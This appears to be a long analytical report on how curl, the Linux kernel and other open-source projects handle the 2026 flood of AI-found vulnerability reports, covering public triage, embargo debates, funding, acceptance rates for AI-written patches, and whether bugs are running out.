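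Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains the procedure. A maintainer labels each new report ASSESS, and anyone may comment on whether it describes a vulnerability. The team then changes the label to NONE, LOW or MEDIUM, and reassesses the report if someone makes a convincing objection. Confirmed vulnerabilities get a CVE number immediately. The draft advisory is also open for comments, but the team doesn't send the details to the CVE database until release day.

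Stenberg admitted that each report takes as much work as before. He hoped outsiders would do some of that work, particularly checking the fixes before a release, so that people searching for similar mistakes afterwards would find fewer. Linux distributions could also follow the fixes as they were made.

Attackers can also read the tracker. Stenberg wrote that the policy gives "bad people a slightly longer window of opportunity" and that he saw no way to avoid this. curl has a release every eight weeks, so the window can last almost two months. Anthropic's batch of 45 findings arrived on 5 November and the next release is due on 9 December, so users will wait up to five weeks for fixes to five vulnerabilities that anyone can read about. Stenberg reported on 18 November that the team had not yet fixed eleven of the 41 real faults in the batch.

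He accepts this because flaws below HIGH are "not terrible". That is true for users as a whole, but less so for the few who are affected. The team often rates a flaw LOW because it needs a rare option or protocol, but that rarity doesn't make the flaw less serious for people who depend on the option.

Some people also warned Stenberg that a reporter might post a HIGH flaw in public by mistake. He replied that reporters practically never understate a problem. The November batch fits this, since the team raised none of Anthropic's severity grades. But most of his experience is with people who wanted credit for a serious find. He also says that AI models are bad at judging severity, so as models grade more of the reports, more grades may be too high or too low.

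### First results

The clearest benefit so far is that the team can reclassify a claimed vulnerability as an ordinary bug by changing a label. Stenberg described this as "so friction free" now that each report is on GitHub. On HackerOne, the team had to close the report and open a public one.

Outsiders have helped. By 21 November, more than 200 people had contributed code to curl in 2026, a record. Fourteen people had made at least ten changes each that year, and five of them were newcomers. Stenberg thinks the new policy gives people who want to help more places to start. But most of the year was over before the policy began, so it can't account for much of the record. The help he describes is mostly with fixing bugs. He had also hoped for help with judging them, but the maintainers seem to have done most of that themselves. In his post on the Anthropic batch, he wrote that they "worked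 fiercely" for days to reach a first verdict on all 45.

Stenberg also invited readers of his 14 November letter to comment on the 18 draft advisories then open. If strangers catch an error in an advisory or an incomplete fix before 9 December, that would be direct evidence for the policy. It would also be useful to compare the number of reports of similar mistakes in the weeks after the release with the ten a day that followed the October release.

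The policy probably caused little of the drop from ten reports a day in October to eight a week in late November. The October rush came just after a release with a record number of vulnerabilities and would have faded anyway. Stenberg had written that the team expected no decrease for several months.

### The higher standard for LOW

At about the same time, the team began to label more minor claims NONE instead of LOW, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

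The stricter standard reduces the work after an assessment, such as writing an advisory, getting a CVE number, finding the affected versions, and making backports for paying customers. The assessment itself takes just as long. The team classed 36 of the 45 Anthropic findings as just bugs. If it had rated a third of those LOW under the old standard, it would have had to write twelve more advisories and, at the autumn average of 2.3 backports per vulnerability, make about 28 more backports.

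The team still intends to fix the bugs it labels NONE. But a distribution that stays on an old version of curl usually picks out only the fixes that have a CVE number, so its users may not get these fixes until they move to a newer version. The delay does them almost no harm if the team has judged the bug correctly. The report and the reasons for rejecting it are public, so others can see if the team made a mistake.

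### Why curl doesn't ignore AI reports

Opponents of AI keep advising Stenberg to go much further and ignore every report written with AI help, which at curl would mean ignoring every report.

Stenberg refuses because some of the flaws are real, and he thinks leaving one unfixed because of how somebody found it would be close to a "betrayal" of curl's users.

The project's only legal obligation to fix flaws comes from the support contracts that some maintainers sell. Customers buy those contracts because of curl's record, which would suffer if users learned that the team had known about a vulnerability and done nothing.

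They would probably learn of it, because the reporter can appeal and have someone else issue a CVE number. curl would then have a published vulnerability with no fix, described by someone who knows the code less well.

The curl team ignored all reporters in July without any known harm. This doesn't prove the critics right, because the team had asked reporters to return in August and so had only postponed their reports. The critics' advice makes most sense for trivial findings, and the team has partly followed it there by raising its standard for LOW severity.

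### Tarreau's case against embargoes

Stenberg thinks getting more help is worth the loss of secrecy. Tarreau, of the kernel's security list, thinks secrecy often no longer protects anyone. In the LinkedIn thread that Elektroniktidningen reported on, he called embargoes "pointless for vulnerabilities found by widely available tools", since somebody else can publish the same flaw the next day.

Tarreau gave his reasons on oss-security, a public mailing list, in a discussion called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He argued that an embargo makes sense as long as attackers don't know about the flaw. But if an ordinary AI model can find it, some attackers may already have found it, and users stay exposed while the maintainers hold back the fix. He doesn't think having weaker models would stop attackers, because someone determined enough can run a small model repeatedly until it finds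 the flaw. He therefore merges each fix at once, leaves unnecessary details out of the description, and issues a release.

There is some evidence that several people often find the same flaw at almost the same time. One participant in the discussion had received duplicate reports from independent groups while the first was still under embargo. Kroah-Hartman replied that the kernel had received duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

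Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, had started the discussion because he was tempted to give up embargoes for AI-found flaws. His teams were so overloaded that they had begun to break embargoes by accident, and developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with the fix. He also thought more people could work on the reports if they were public.

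Stanley relayed the best counterargument, which came from colleagues. AI searches are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could repeat one is like saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any vulnerability. That has always been true, and embargoes were still useful. Echo's scanner comparison supports this argument, since most issues were found by only one of three models. Maintainers notice when several people report the same flaw and may forget how many flaws are reported only once.

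Jacob Bachmeyer answered that one attacker with a similar model is enough, and that a team can't know who else has found the flaw and kept quiet. He wrote that refusing an embargo is prudent if it causes delay.

The answer depends on how likely it is that an attacker finds the flaw independently and on how much time a team saves by working in public. Suppose a project needs 30 days from report to release if it works in secret and 10 days if it works in public. Publication lets every attacker know about the flaw for those 10 days. Under secrecy, if *p* is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently, users face an informed attacker for at most 30 × *p* days on average. Publication is safer only if

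30 × *p* > 10

which means that *p* must be above one third. The real threshold is higher, because an attacker may find the flaw late in the 30 days, and because publication informs many attackers instead of one.

A chance of one in three is plausible for the Linux kernel, whose security list gets duplicates every day, but much less plausible for a small library that hardly anybody scans. The argument barely applies to curl, because a public report usually has to wait for the same scheduled release as a private one. If both routes take eight weeks, publication can't reduce the exposure, however large *p* is. This is a good reason for curl to keep its HIGH and CRITICAL flaws private, and it leaves the work saved as the only justification for the policy on less severe flaws.

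ROI AI, a company that reports bugs, called public reports "absurd" because they put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. That is a fair objection to curl's policy but not to Tarreau's, because he publishes the fix without explaining the flaw.

Tarreau's quiet fixes have a different drawback. Yves-Alexis Perez of the Linux distribution Debian told him that distributors can't read every change in every project, so they miss important fixes if nobody points them out. Kroah-Hartman suggested that a European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, would solve this by requiring projects to report their security fixes from the end of 2027, which was then about 18 months away. Distributors could then follow those reports.

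Attackers may also notice quiet fixes. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, Jeff Kaufman (2026) writes that after the Linux vulnerability Copy Fail was published, Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes were insufficient and posted another patch the same day. Kim followed the usual procedure, in which the patch is public but only a closed list of security engineers learns why it matters. Someone else noticed the patch, worked out its purpose and published the explanation, which ended the embargo.

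Stanley didn't abolish his embargoes in the end, but he said he would keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary ones. Others have moved further. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle said the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three programs that run the internet's naming system (BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS) seemed to share Stanley's view.

### The Linux kernel's rule for AI-found bugs

In early May, Tarreau proposed new instructions explaining which bugs belong on the kernel's private security list. Torvalds thought they should go further, and by 6 May he had suggested in an email a simple rule that any security bug found by AI is public. According to Tom's Hardware, he later wrote that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret".

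The new documentation came with Linux 7.1, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Under the autumn version of the kernel's *Security bugs*, anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public". The stated reason is that several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Reporters should not publish a reproducer, but should mention that they have one and send it to maintainers who ask.

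The kernel's developers therefore decide whether a bug should be reported publicly based on how it was found, whereas curl's team decides based on how serious it is. Under the kernel's rule, Tong would have had to describe curl's HTTP/2 flaw in public in September, a month before curl's users could get the fix.

The kernel's rule has two weak points. Reporters who prefer the private list can leave out any mention of AI, as curl's reporters soon learned to do when a form asked about it. And withholding the reproducer protects users less than it used to, because an attacker with a good description of the bug can now ask an AI model to write the reproducer.

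Private reports are still possible. The security list is for urgent bugs that attackers can easily exploit on a correctly configured system, and people who aren't sure whether their bug qualifies should report it privately. Once a fix exists, the team will delay its release by at most seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases, and only to allow time for testing and distribution.

The rest of the guidance is about saving maintainers' time:

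- The report must be short and in plain text, with the important facts first.
- It should stick to consequences that the reporter has verified.
- The reporter should test the reproducer and propose a tested fix.
- A bug in a file that has one maintainer and hasn't changed for over a year probably affects almost nobody, so there is no need to report it as urgent.

Developers may ignore reports that don't meet these standards. This is a milder form of the advice that Stenberg rejects, since reports are ignored because they are badly made, not because a model wrote them. People who use an AI assistant should also have it read the instructions before it starts, which might improve reports from people who would never read the instructions themselves.

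The four ways of handling a flaw differ in how much an attacker can learn before users have a fixed version:

| Practice | What outsiders can read before the release |
|---|---|
| curl, HIGH and CRITICAL | no details until the fix becomes public, at most 48 hours earlier |
| Tarreau's quiet fixes | the changed code, with little explanation |
| Linux kernel, bugs found with AI | a description but no reproducer |
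| curl, LOW and MEDIUM | the report, the discussion and the draft advisory |

Nobody appears to have published a count of reports to the kernel's private list since the new rule, so it is unclear whether the rule has reduced them.

### Other bounties

The Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded programme that had paid for flaws in widely used open-source software since 2013, stopped taking submissions around the end of March 2026. curl's team closed its bounty because the money attracted made-up problems, but the Internet Bug Bounty had trouble with real ones. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, its managers said the programme was meant to support both "discovery and remediation" and that they had to reconsider its incentives. AI was making flaws easier to find, and paying people to find more did little to get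 them fixed.

Node.js had paid reporters through its bug bounty programme since 2016 and had to stop when the money ran out. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* makes clear that the project did not choose to stop. The OpenJS Foundation listed such pauses among its critical challenges, so the halt to payments was a setback for Node.js, though curl's team had wanted one.

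Node.js is a useful second test because its payments ended for reasons unrelated to the quality of its own reports, and reporters could still use HackerOne. In June, the project fixed at least twice as many vulnerabilities as in a usual security release, so the loss of payments didn't stop people from finding and reporting real flaws. Some of those reports must have come in before payments stopped, though. Node.js had also by then restricted its HackerOne page to people with a record of valid reports, which would have kept out many bad reports even if payments had continued.

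According to the Slashdot article, Google stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its bounty for open-source software a month before the Internet Bug Bounty's pause. On 1 October, Google paused all submissions of product vulnerabilities to the same bounty, which suggests that the ban hadn't been enough. The ban would have been hard to enforce, since a reporter can deny using AI and the reader has only the text to go by.

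## Money, staff and AI-written patches

Changing the rules spared curl's team some work but didn't add people to it. During 2026, companies that build AI models, and many that depend on open-source code, offered grants, free use of their models, paid engineers and ready-made patches. Most have said how much they are giving, but few have published figures on what got fixed as a result.

### Grants and credits

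On 17 March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a $12.5 million grant from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the foundation's projects, OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, manage the money. Stenberg was offered access to Mythos through Alpha-Omega. The foundation didn't name recipients or say what each donor gave, though a manager at AWS put its additional contribution to Alpha-Omega at $2.5 million. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes the same pledge, so adding up donations from press releases could count it twice.

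This is a lot of money for Alpha-Omega, which puts its total grants to date at a little over $20 million, but it is small compared with the work. At Contrast's hourly rate, a year of triage would cost a project as busy as curl between $63,000 and $252,000. The whole grant would pay for one year of triage at 50 to 200 such projects, with nothing left for writing fixes. Anthropic alone had sent reports to 281 projects by May.

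Kroah-Hartman warned in the announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He thought OpenSSF could help because it had people who could support the overworked maintainers with triage.

Much of the other help comes as credits for the donors' own products. Anthropic's promise of up to $100 million in free use for Glasswing participants is eight times the joint grant. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announces another $5.5 million, partly in credits for Microsoft's cloud service, for a fund that trains maintainers in security. OpenAI is subsidising roughly 20 trillion tokens of Codex Security use for both private and open-source code, according to Digital Trends' *The maker of ChatGPT wants to make open source projects*. Credits presumably cost a company less than their list price. Maintainers can use them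 to reproduce bugs or test patches but not to pay salaries, and using them for scanning will produce more findings that somebody has to judge.

### Paid security engineers

Alpha-Omega has been paying for staff since May 2026. Its *SEIRs* describes 26 "security engineers in residence" who work inside 11 open-source communities, including Rust, PHP, Ruby, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. They check findings before maintainers see them and help with fixes and publication. The first contracts ran for six months, and Alpha-Omega has renewed the programme for another six.

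It projects that the engineers will have "validated, triaged or remediated" about 7,300 findings in a six-month period, or around eleven per engineer per week. The number is an extrapolation from two-week surveys. Dismissing a false report counts the same as shipping a fix, so the total doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the programme has fixed.

Drupal, a system for building websites, provides better evidence. Its security team published 256 advisories from June to October, more than in the previous 30 months combined, so the monthly rate rose at least sixfold. Funded staff helped the volunteers with the work, but AI-assisted searches also gave them far more to publish, and nobody knows how much the volunteers would have published alone. The account comes from the Drupal Association, which has an interest in showing that the funding worked.

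Other open-source groups increasingly need more help than short contracts can provide. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports two programming languages, reports that its monthly CVEs rose from one in January to 80 in August, and says it needs sustained funding. OSTIF, a non-profit that helps secure open-source projects, has six researchers working through a backlog of about 450 reported issues.

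Node.js also has one of these engineers to deal with new findings. It lost its bounty funding in the same year and stopped paying outsiders to find flaws. That seems a sensible trade when flaws are easy to find. curl is not on the list of communities.

### curl's sponsors and customers

In his post about the pressure on the team, Stenberg asked companies that use curl commercially to buy support contracts, so that the project could pay more developers and spread the work. But he wrote, "I totally expect us to ride out this storm by ourselves." He was a little jealous of projects that had once shipped a horrible bug, because some of them got funding and full-time engineers afterwards.

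The following month, Stenberg thanked two new sponsors, Automattic (the company behind WordPress.com) and CodeRabbit AI, which were each giving $1,000 a month. At $72 an hour, the combined $24,000 a year would pay for about six and a half hours of triage a week, while curl needs between 17 and 67 hours at the April rate. Given what the project spends its donations on, the money probably doesn't pay for any triage.

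Stenberg reports in *What the bliss taught us* that the July break brought no new support contracts. His forecast about money has held up well. This isn't surprising, because a company that pays nothing gets the same fixed release as one that pays, and nobody outside the team notices a problem as long as the team keeps up. Paying customers also get backports and early warning of serious flaws, but that evidently wasn't enough to bring in new ones in July.

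He was too pessimistic about other kinds of help. Since May, curl has had a full audit from Aisle, a week of work from a security engineer at the consultancy Trail of Bits, and a record number of volunteers.

### More contributors and more to review

curl has accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, and in his letter of 5 December Stenberg expected the year also to set a record for first-time authors. In the September release, 29 of the 43 authors were new, according to Stenberg's release notes. He thinks AI explains much of this, because it gives people both help and confidence.

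The number of people credited is a weaker sign of help with the code, because it includes people who contributed without writing any. A flood of reports gives a project more people to thank even if nobody new is fixing anything. Stenberg thanked 102 people in the notes for the June release, about ten more than ever before. The September release credits 85 people, nearly twice its number of authors.

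New contributors also take up maintainers' time. In his letter of 24 October, Stenberg described a steep rise over about a month in pull requests made at least partly with AI. He didn't mind the use of AI if the change was good, but the quality was uneven. Many people pasted in a long "word salad" from the model instead of talking to the maintainers, and he suspected that some of them didn't understand the change they were submitting. Review is slow when the person who sent a change can't explain why it works.

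The team therefore allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. The limit is meant to make people finish one change properly before they send more. It stops a single person with an AI agent from filling the queue, but it doesn't cap the total. If everyone who wrote code for the September release had two pull requests open, there would be 86.

Maintainers still approve every change themselves, with AI review tools as an extra check. The extra reviewing, which Stenberg welcomes on balance, will probably pay off. Volunteers have taken over part of the fixing, and some of the most active newcomers may eventually know the code well enough to judge vulnerabilities. In the meantime, the people who review the new patches are largely the same people who assess the reports. (curl's experience is evidently not unusual: Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the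 review load on open-source projects*, covers a similar warning in a publication of the ACM, a society for computer scientists.)

### How many AI-written patches maintainers accept

Many of the 45 findings that OSS Scanner sent to curl in November came with a suggested patch. Stenberg wrote that some patches were "almost exactly" what was needed. More often, a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. He gave no numbers, so the share of patches that curl accepted is unknown, though it was evidently below half.

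The fullest public figures come from Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI and Trail of Bits announced in June. In each project, an engineer spends a week looking for bugs with OpenAI's models, checks every finding by hand, and prepares patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the first week covered 19 projects and led to 64 pull requests, and that maintainers had already merged 37 of them. Besides security fixes, the pull requests included tests and features that the maintainers had been meaning to add.

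By early November, the programme covered 72 codebases. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists 2,055 reported issues and 679 patches, 472 of them accepted and 207 still open. Maintainers had accepted 70% of the patches, but the accepted patches covered only 23% of the issues.

Both percentages are uncertain because the 472 accepted and 207 open patches add up to exactly 679, with none counted as rejected. Unless maintainers have never turned a patch down, which would be remarkable, the count either omits rejected patches or still treats them as open. The true acceptance rate could therefore be lower than 70%.

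The 23%, though, may be too low. Trail of Bits describes the remaining 1,376 issues as awaiting a patch, but that number is the total minus the patches. Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, a detailed list from slightly earlier, notes that the total includes reports closed during triage, some of which presumably never needed a patch. The list may also contain repeats. Four entries for Scapy, a tool for building and inspecting network traffic, describe PostgreSQL database traffic stopping a capture. They look like one fault, and each links to a fix.

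| Programme | Findings | Patches written | Accepted by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet, first week | hundreds | 64 pull requests | 37 (58%) |
| Patch the Planet, early November | 2,055 | 679 | 472 (70%) |
| Athena, June | over 20,000 | over 2,000 | – |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, 2 November | 5,087 reported | – | 629 flaws patched, whoever wrote the fix |

Athena is a group of about two dozen companies led by Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software. The figures in SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) show one patch for every ten findings. They count patches the group developed, whether or not projects accepted them.

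Maintainers fixed 23% of the issues reported by Patch the Planet, against 12% of those from Anthropic's scans. This fits the idea that patches help, but the programmes also differ in other ways. Patch the Planet works with projects that want to take part and first asks them where help would be useful. Anthropic contacted many projects that hadn't asked for anything, and it prioritises severe flaws, which may take longer to fix.

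It's also impossible to tell how much of the 472 patches AI wrote, because Trail of Bits' engineers use the models throughout and then revise the results. The acceptance rate therefore reflects the work of experts using AI. One maintainer, quoted anonymously on the programme's website, said the findings came with "working patches that only needed minor tweaks on our side". The programme uses the website to recruit projects, so unhappy maintainers are unlikely to be quoted there.

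curl's week with Trail of Bits was less spectacular. It produced a list of 22 issues, which Stenberg said in June gave the team "a little more to work on". One was a confirmed vulnerability. The rest were ordinary bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

Fully automatic systems can write patches too. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that the system that won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found and patched real bugs in complex open-source projects. Several members of that team now work on Microsoft's scanner, Codename MDASH. Google DeepMind mentioned its patching tool, CodeMender, in the March grant announcement but gave no results.

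Maintainers may still refuse a patch that passes a competition's tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested this with ordinary bugs. AI models compete on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and software grades their answers by running tests. When maintainers were asked about AI-written patches that had passed, they often said they would not merge them. The tests rarely rejected an acceptable patch, doing so for only one issue in a smaller check of 27. Security patches could do better or worse, but a passed test is weak evidence that a maintainer has no work left to do.

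Some projects don't want AI to write fixes. The FreeBSD Foundation, whose operating system is also in Alpha-Omega's programme, uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, but people write every patch by hand.

### Who should write the fix

Many maintainers and some companies think that whoever finds a flaw should help fix it. "Anyone can file an issue, flex, and walk away," Trail of Bits wrote when it announced its first patches. Wolf and Cochran of GitHub likewise argue in the title of their post that maintainers need fixes instead of more AI bug reports. A reader who had worked on the kernel's instructions told Stenberg that reporters should always propose a patch, because developers discuss problems by discussing code. Even a bad patch shows whether the reporter has understood the fault.

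Another reasonable complaint is that it is unfair for companies that sell AI models and scanners to get publicity from every flaw they find while maintainers are left with the work. A reader's comment on Schneier's blog quotes an unusually harsh version, in which reporting flaws without patches "looks like pressure to pay for protection". That version goes too far, since Anthropic charged curl nothing for its scans and attached patches to many of the November findings.

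Requiring everyone who reports a flaw to supply a fix would also cause problems, because many people who can now find a flaw can't repair it. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) reports that Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, said banks had contacted the company about vulnerabilities that they had found with AI models but weren't equipped to fix. If such a bank had to write a patch before reporting anything, it might burden maintainers with an unchecked AI-written one, or keep quiet and leave users exposed.

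Projects don't always need outsiders to supply a patch. When Trail of Bits privately reported eight issues in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. They knew the code, so a clear and correct report was enough. At curl, too, writing the fix is the easier part of the work, and that is the part an outside patch helps with.

So it is more useful to demand that large-scale finders check each finding against the project's own rules and remove duplicates before sending their reports. This is a fair demand of a company that sends dozens of reports at once, but much less fair of a volunteer who has stumbled on one bug.

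AI companies have responded in different ways. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) largely accepts the argument, saying that "discovery alone does not protect users" and that engineers must review findings first because the models still produce many false positives. Participants also get model access and credits. These commitments apply only to the programme, which reached 72 codebases by November. In the same announcement, OpenAI lists 34 confirmed vulnerabilities in FreeBSD and 24 working exploits for the Linux kernel from its other research, but doesn't say who will write the patches.

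Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends reports that no human has reviewed, but only to projects that have asked for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Skipping human review is faster, and a project can leave if the reports aren't worth the trouble. But it also leaves all the triage to the maintainers, as curl's team discovered in November.

Trail of Bits also wants maintainers to write down what they count as a vulnerability, preferably in a file that AI tools are set up to read. It found that models rate everything critical without guidance, and that this documentation can cut false positives. Such documentation worked very well for pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library. But a clear policy can't help if the reporter's tool ignores it. curl has long published a list of problems that normally don't qualify as vulnerabilities, and reporters still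 send them.

Other companies are setting up shared teams. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others joined the Linux Foundation's plan to coordinate fixes for flaws in critical projects in an open letter, Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*. Akrites was due to begin taking reports in September, according to Poireault's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026). The American government announced a similar clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July. Both could spare maintainers many duplicate reports if finders use them, but a researcher who wants credit quickly has little reason to go through a central office.

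Some of the new efforts mainly serve paying users. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat started Lightwell, a $5 billion initiative, to protect Red Hat's business customers from flaws in the open-source versions they run. Athena plans to build secured versions of affected projects before the flaws become public, so users of those builds will be protected first. Neither approach necessarily reduces the original project's work, since it still has to review the fix and release it to everyone else.

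Stenberg himself has asked the companies that ship curl in their products, not the scanner makers, to pay for its upkeep. The money would go to people who already know the code. It would cover work that outside patches don't, such as judging reports, reviewing other people's fixes and writing advisories. So far, few of those companies have agreed to pay.

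## Whether the supply of bugs will run out

curl's team would need much less outside help if scanners were about to run out of things to find. In his letter of 8 May 2026, Stenberg wrote that people kept asking him how long the pace could last, so he had checked the project's data and written a blog post, *Approaching zero bugs?*

### The hopeful argument

A program has a finite amount of code and so a finite number of faults. Stenberg compares AI tools to a better filter in a swimming pool, which takes out more rubbish without adding any. If maintainers fix faults faster than they introduce new ones, fewer remain. Projects can also run the same tools on new code before releasing it, so releases should contain fewer new faults.

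Mozilla made the strongest claim that the supply will run out in April, after fixing the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities it had found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that the "defects are finite" and that defenders can now hope to find them all. Until now, attackers had the advantage because they needed only one flaw and could spend months of expert work on it, while defenders had to protect everything. If a machine can cheaply find whatever an expert can, defenders can find those flaws before attackers do.

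Whether the supply of bugs will run out depends on whether future models discover kinds of flaws that today's experts can't imagine. Mozilla thinks they won't, because people designed Firefox in separate parts that a human can reason about, and Mythos Preview had found nothing that an elite researcher couldn't have found. In a footnote, Mozilla concedes that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that the difficulty of finding bugs might then grow as fast as the tools improve.

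Mozilla was writing when it was fixing far more bugs than usual. According to a chart described by Willison, it fixed roughly 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs a month in 2025, 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. The chart ends there, so it shows a large supply of bugs but no sign of the supply running out.

### Where new bugs come from

Stenberg replies that maintainers keep adding bugs, in fixes and in new features, and that better tools will find bugs that today's tools miss.

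Bad fixes alone can't sustain a flood of bug reports. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults and one fix in twenty introduces another. Fixing all 1,000 creates 50 new faults, and fixing those creates two or three more, for a total of about 1,053. New features matter more because an active project never stops adding them. Even with perfect tools, the number of vulnerabilities found each year would fall only to the number that developers add each year.

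Each year's new code adds fairly few vulnerabilities to curl. A May 2024 copy of curl's *Dashboard*, the project's page of statistics, traces four known vulnerabilities to code from 2020, seven to 2021 and eight to 2022. People have surely found more from those years since, but even twice as many would be far below the 88 that curl will have published in 2026 if everything now pending comes out. Most of those 88 must therefore come from a backlog that built up over many years, and that backlog can shrink.

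curl's experience gives partial support to the idea that scanners will catch new mistakes before release. curl's table of vulnerabilities shows that three of the flaws published in June 2026 first shipped in November 2025 or January 2026, after ZeroPath and Aisle had done their first big scans. So new flaws still got through. But they lasted only five to eight months, when the typical curl vulnerability had lasted seven years.

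The team also reduces the supply by deleting code. It dropped RTMP, a streaming protocol, in April and an old login method called TLS-SRP in September. Stenberg's notes for the September release list more planned removals, including HTTP/2 server push, which lets a server send files the client hasn't requested. One of the vulnerabilities published the same day had been in the server push code since 2015.

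In October, Stenberg wrote that there is "an almost infinite number" of ways to combine libcurl's options, protocols and functions, and that AI tools will keep trying them. A program can set 308 options on a transfer, which makes 47,278 pairs and about 4.8 million groups of three, not counting the values each option can take or the order of the calls.

However, one faulty line can cause trouble in thousands of combinations, and one fix then repairs them all, so there can be far fewer bugs than combinations. The combinations are a problem mainly because each can produce another report that someone has to read. Many also behave in ways the documentation doesn't mention, so the team has to decide whether that behavior is a fault at all.

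### Stenberg's test

In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg proposed a way to tell whether the supply of bugs is running out. If tools can find nearly every bug, they will soon have found all the old ones, leaving only recent mistakes to report. The time that newly reported vulnerabilities have spent in the code should then drop towards zero, and the number of bugfixes should fall too. curl doesn't record the age of ordinary bugs, so the age test covers only vulnerabilities.

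In an invented example, a project has published nine vulnerabilities that were in the code for 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 20 years. The median is seven years and the average is a little over eight, similar to curl's figures. The table shows what happens as people find more vulnerabilities.

| Vulnerabilities | Median age | Average age |
|---|---|---|
| The original nine | 7 years | 8.3 years |
| Plus four that are 3, 6, 8 and 14 years old | 7 years | 8.2 years |
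| Plus four that are only weeks old | 4 years | 5.8 years |
| Plus eight that are only weeks old | 1 year | 4.4 years |

If tools keep finding flaws of all ages, the median age of discovered flaws stays the same. If they find only new flaws, the median falls, but with a delay, because earlier discoveries remain in the calculation.

curl's real figures had hardly moved by spring 2026. The median was 2,583 days, about seven years, in both March and December 2024. In July 2025, Stenberg wrote in *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) that it had fallen to about six years, possibly as "a temporary blip". By May 2026 he gave it as seven again, with an average of eight, and called the trend stable. The number of bugfixes wasn't falling either. "We are not close," he concluded, though he admitted that one project is very weak evidence.

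Scanners were still finding many very old flaws. Stenberg counts the known vulnerabilities in each release. According to *A curl mountain movie* (2026), the count for the worst release, from December 2013, rose from 87 in July 2025 to 101 in June 2026. Over the same period, the total number of published vulnerabilities rose from 167 to 206. So 14 of the 39 new ones, more than a third, had been in curl for over eleven years.

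### What the later figures show

The vulnerabilities published since then look somewhat younger. The nine that curl's table lists for September 2026 had been in released code for between 15 months and 11 years, with a median of about six years, going by the release dates of the first affected versions. At least nine of the 18 from June were under six years old, and at least six of those were under two. The high-severity flaw that Luna Tong found in September was 19 months old when she reported it.

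This is a slight change in the hopeful direction, but small batches vary a lot. In the first three months of 2024, long before AI scanners were any good, curl published five vulnerabilities that had been in the code for 56, 56, 112, 574 and 3,150 days. Their median age was under four months, yet the flood of valid AI-found reports still followed.

Stenberg's graph also changes slowly, because it covers every vulnerability curl has ever published. The total grew from 188 in April to 215 in September. At least 15 of the 27 additions were under seven years old, but they could have moved the midpoint of such a long list by only a few places. The ages of the vulnerabilities found each year would be a more sensitive test.

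Another weakness of age as a measure is that the oldest code gets older every year, so people can find ever older bugs in it. Stenberg made this point in *keep finding old security problems* (2017), where he also calculated age as a share of the project's lifetime. At the time, the median flaw had been present for 49% of curl's life, and 27% of the flaws had been present for at least 80% of it. The median for September 2026 is six years, only about a fifth of curl's life. This may mean that the oldest code is getting cleaner, or it may just mean that curl now has much more code from its later years.

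Bugfix counts are easier to obtain but harder to interpret:

| Period | Bugfixes | Days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to March 2024 | 500 | 168 | 3.0 |
| Release 8.20.0, April 2026 | 282 | 49 | 5.8 |
| Release 8.21.0, June 2026 | 276 | 56 | 4.9 |
| Release 8.22.0, September 2026 | 302 | 70 | 4.3 |

The rate fell twice after April, as it should under Stenberg's test if bugs are running out. But it was still well above its early 2024 level, and the last period included the summer holidays. In his letter of 5 December, Stenberg wrote that the team kept merging bugfixes "at a high rate".

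The number of bugfixes also depends on how many people are available to write them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and found that the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. At curl, a record number of newcomers sent in changes in 2026. Their help could keep the bugfix rate high even as bugs became scarcer, and a tired team could make the rate fall while many bugs remained.

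### What earlier research found

Long before AI could find vulnerabilities, researchers were arguing about whether the supply would run out. In 2004, Rescorla asked in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* whether the search was worth the effort. Finding and fixing a flaw helps if it leaves fewer for attackers, but publishing it also shows them how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. He looked at whether people found vulnerabilities in a given program less often as it aged. The data couldn't rule out a constant rate over long periods, so he saw no good evidence that fixing vulnerabilities made software much safer.

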